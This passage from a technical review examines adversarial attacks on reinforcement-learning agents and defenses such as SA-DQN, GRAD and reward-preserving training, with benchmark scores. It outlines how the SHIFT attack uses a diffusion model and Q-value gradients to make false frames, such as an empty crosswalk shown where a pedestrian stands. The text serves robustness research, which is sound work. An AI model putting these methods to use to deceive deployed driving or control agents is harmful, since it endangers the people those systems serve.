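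- **Rotation:** There is only one number to search, so trying angles a tenth of a degree apart is cheap. A guarantee is harder, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. The designer would have to split the angles into short ranges and enclose each pixel's values in each range, which adds looseness.

A good policy plausibly exists for such a set. Sun and colleagues point out that shifting or brightening a Pong frame doesn't change the relative positions of the ball and paddles, so the right move stays the same.

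Neither they nor Korkmaz trained SA-DQN on a set of this kind. The closest evidence comes from DMBP, a defense that uses a generative model to reconstruct the true frame from recent ones. After Sun and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to that model's training, the agent scored 20 on Pong frames rotated by 3 degrees and 18.8 on frames shifted by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other. This suggests that training on the relevant edits helps, but it doesn't test SA-DQN's penalty.

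### Changing what the picture shows

Sun and colleagues' main contribution is SHIFT, an attack that changes the meaning of a frame. In their driving example, when a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, the attack shows the car an empty crosswalk.

SHIFT builds its false frames with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The attacker first trains this model on normal play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, each of five denoising steps combines three influences:

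1. The model moves the noisy image toward a frame that plausibly follows the given history.
2. A gradient step lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), as in the corrected critic attack, so that the false frame leads to a costly action.
3. Another gradient step makes the frame more realistic. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal frames, which rebuilds unnatural ones poorly.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames stay close to reality apart from a change such as a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I uses the false frames the agent has already seen to build a consistent but false sequence of events in which, for example, the car has already passed the crosswalk. Both versions need the agent's policy and Q-values, and access to the true state at every step.

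These frames show that an ℓ∞ limit is a poor measure of closeness. Recoloring a 20-pixel car in Freeway by 100 brightness levels changes the frame by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.8, less than the 4.9 produced by changing every pixel by 15/255. But the recoloring has an ℓ∞ distance of 100/255, far outside the box used in training.

The table compares the rewards of plain DQN and SA-DQN under SHIFT, with DQN's reward first in each pair. Doom is a shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator.

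| Environment | DQN, no attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, up to a quarter of steps | SHIFT-I, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 / −21 | −20.8 / −20.8 | −21 / −20.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 19.4 | 19.6 / 27.6 | 12.2 / 19.4 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 / 3 | 50 / 80 | 0 / 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 / 480 | 160 / 2,820 | 0 / 0 |
| Doom | 75 | −354 / −375 | 55 / 62 | −318 / −337 |
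| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 / 5.4 | 20.8 / 6.7 | 6.2 / 3.7 |

SA-DQN kept a useful score only on Freeway and, under the less frequent SHIFT-O attack, on Doom. Its worst Freeway score was 43% below plain DQN's score without an attack, although Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defenses and cuts rewards by more than 50%. They don't report SA-DQN's reward without an attack, so its low scores in AirSim may partly be because it drives worse even without one.

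A designer could include such frames in B(s), but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose B(s) for an occupied crosswalk includes the picture of an empty one. When the adversary shows that picture, an agent without memory has to act as it would at an empty crosswalk. It must therefore either brake at every empty crosswalk or risk hitting someone. No training method can remove this choice, because the observation no longer shows whether the crosswalk is occupied.

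Computation is another obstacle. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds per frame, ten times as long as PGD. Running it once for each of SA-DQN's 6 million training frames, one at a time, would take two weeks. A guaranteed bound would have to cover every frame the diffusion model could generate, over several passes through a large network.

Memory or a second sensor is a more promising defense. An agent with memory could detect that a pedestrian has suddenly disappeared under SHIFT-O, and Sun and colleagues note that a single true frame can expose SHIFT-I. But memory helps little when it is filled with false frames. DMBP, which uses the last four frames, scored −14 on Pong under SHIFT-O at every step and −20.6 under SHIFT-I.

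### Errors that drift

Real errors often persist from one moment to the next. A GPS reading that is a meter too far north is likely to be too far north a second later, while the SA-MDP adversary may place it a meter north and then a meter south. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to the usual one. If *pₜ* is the error at step *t*, then

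‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. With ε = 1 meter, the GPS error then takes at least ten steps to swing from one meter north to one meter south. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect.

Such an adversary has to remember its last error, so it is not Markovian. But its false observations all lie in B(s), so by Lemma 1 it cannot harm a fixed, memoryless agent more than the optimal SA-MDP adversary can.

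The experiments seem to contradict this. WocaR-PPO, the worst-case-aware method described earlier, did badly against coupled attacks. In one test, its reward rose as a larger ε̄ gave the attacker more freedom. Extra options can't make an optimal attacker weaker, so the less restricted attackers must have been poorly trained. Liang and colleagues say that the second limit narrows the search and can help an attacker find a strong strategy. Their result is therefore better evidence that standard attack tests overstate robustness than that B(s) leaves out perturbations. The effect may also depend on the task. In Sun and colleagues' Freeway tests, a defended agent scored 28.5 under a coupled version of PA-AD and 29.0 under the ordinary version.

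Liang and colleagues propose GRAD, a defense that maintains growing collections of agents and adversaries. Each round trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of the existing agents. On five simulated robot tasks, GRAD earned on average 45% more reward under coupled observation attacks than the strongest alternative. The main comparison included WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA but not SA-PPO.

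The defenders' reply is partly right about coupled errors. Existing training already covers them, because a drifting error can reach any point in the box over several steps. But B(s) depends only on the current state, so it can't express the second limit, on how fast the error changes, and SA-MDP training can't benefit from slower errors. Adding the last error to the state doesn't fully solve this, because the adversary would then change part of the true state, which the model forbids. An agent with memory could benefit, for example by estimating the drift from how its readings change as it moves.

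### Attacks that are too strong

Others object that worst-case attacks can make a task too hard for the agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge that becomes virtually impossible to cross if an attacker can corrupt everything the agent sees on it. The agent should learn to take a slightly longer detour if one exists, but if the bridge is the only route, training against such an attack teaches the agent nothing about crossing.

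They therefore limit an attack by its effect on the achievable reward. Let Q_clean be the best possible value of an action without an attack, and Q_worst the best possible value under the strongest allowed attack. An attack is reward-preserving at level α (not the constant from Theorem 5) if some policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

With values of 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

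The choice of α determines how much reward the agent should give up for safety. Roughly, the safer of two options is preferable when its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss in the normal case. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 normally and 0 under attack, and the detour is worth 90 and 50. With α = 0.6, the agent should take the detour, because its gain of 50 exceeds 1.5 × 10 = 15. With α = 0.9, the threshold rises to 9 × 10 = 90, which is more than 50, so the agent should take the bridge.

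For neural networks, Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return for each state and attack size. At every step, they find the largest size that keeps the predicted return above the required level, then draw the actual size from a random distribution scaled by that maximum. They use a gradient attack to choose the direction of the perturbation.

They tested this on HalfCheetah with SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, using ℓ2 attacks on the observations and three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Agents trained at random sizes were robust over a wider range, but an agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every size tested and without an attack. The test attacks had fixed sizes, so the advantage didn't come from an easier test. However, the comparison covers only one task and doesn't include an agent trained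 with the SA-MDP penalty. In a separate grid example, ordinary robust planning avoided the path to the goal while the reward-preserving version reached the goal, but the adversary changed the transitions, not the observations.

Part of the complaint doesn't apply to SA-MDP training, because the agent collects its data from true observations and can still reach the far side of the bridge. But a heavy penalty can make the agent overly cautious, and SA-PPO's loss of natural reward on HalfCheetah is consistent with this.

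The defenders' reply is easy to implement, since B(s) can be a small box on the bridge and a large one elsewhere, and both gradient searches and relaxations handle boxes of any size. Choosing the sizes is harder, because it requires estimates of the return under attack, which change as the agent learns. Smaller boxes in critical states may help an agent learn, much as raising epsilon gradually does. But they describe the danger poorly, because a sensor doesn't become more accurate when the agent steps onto a bridge. Tests and certificates for the finished agent should use the errors that can occur in those states.
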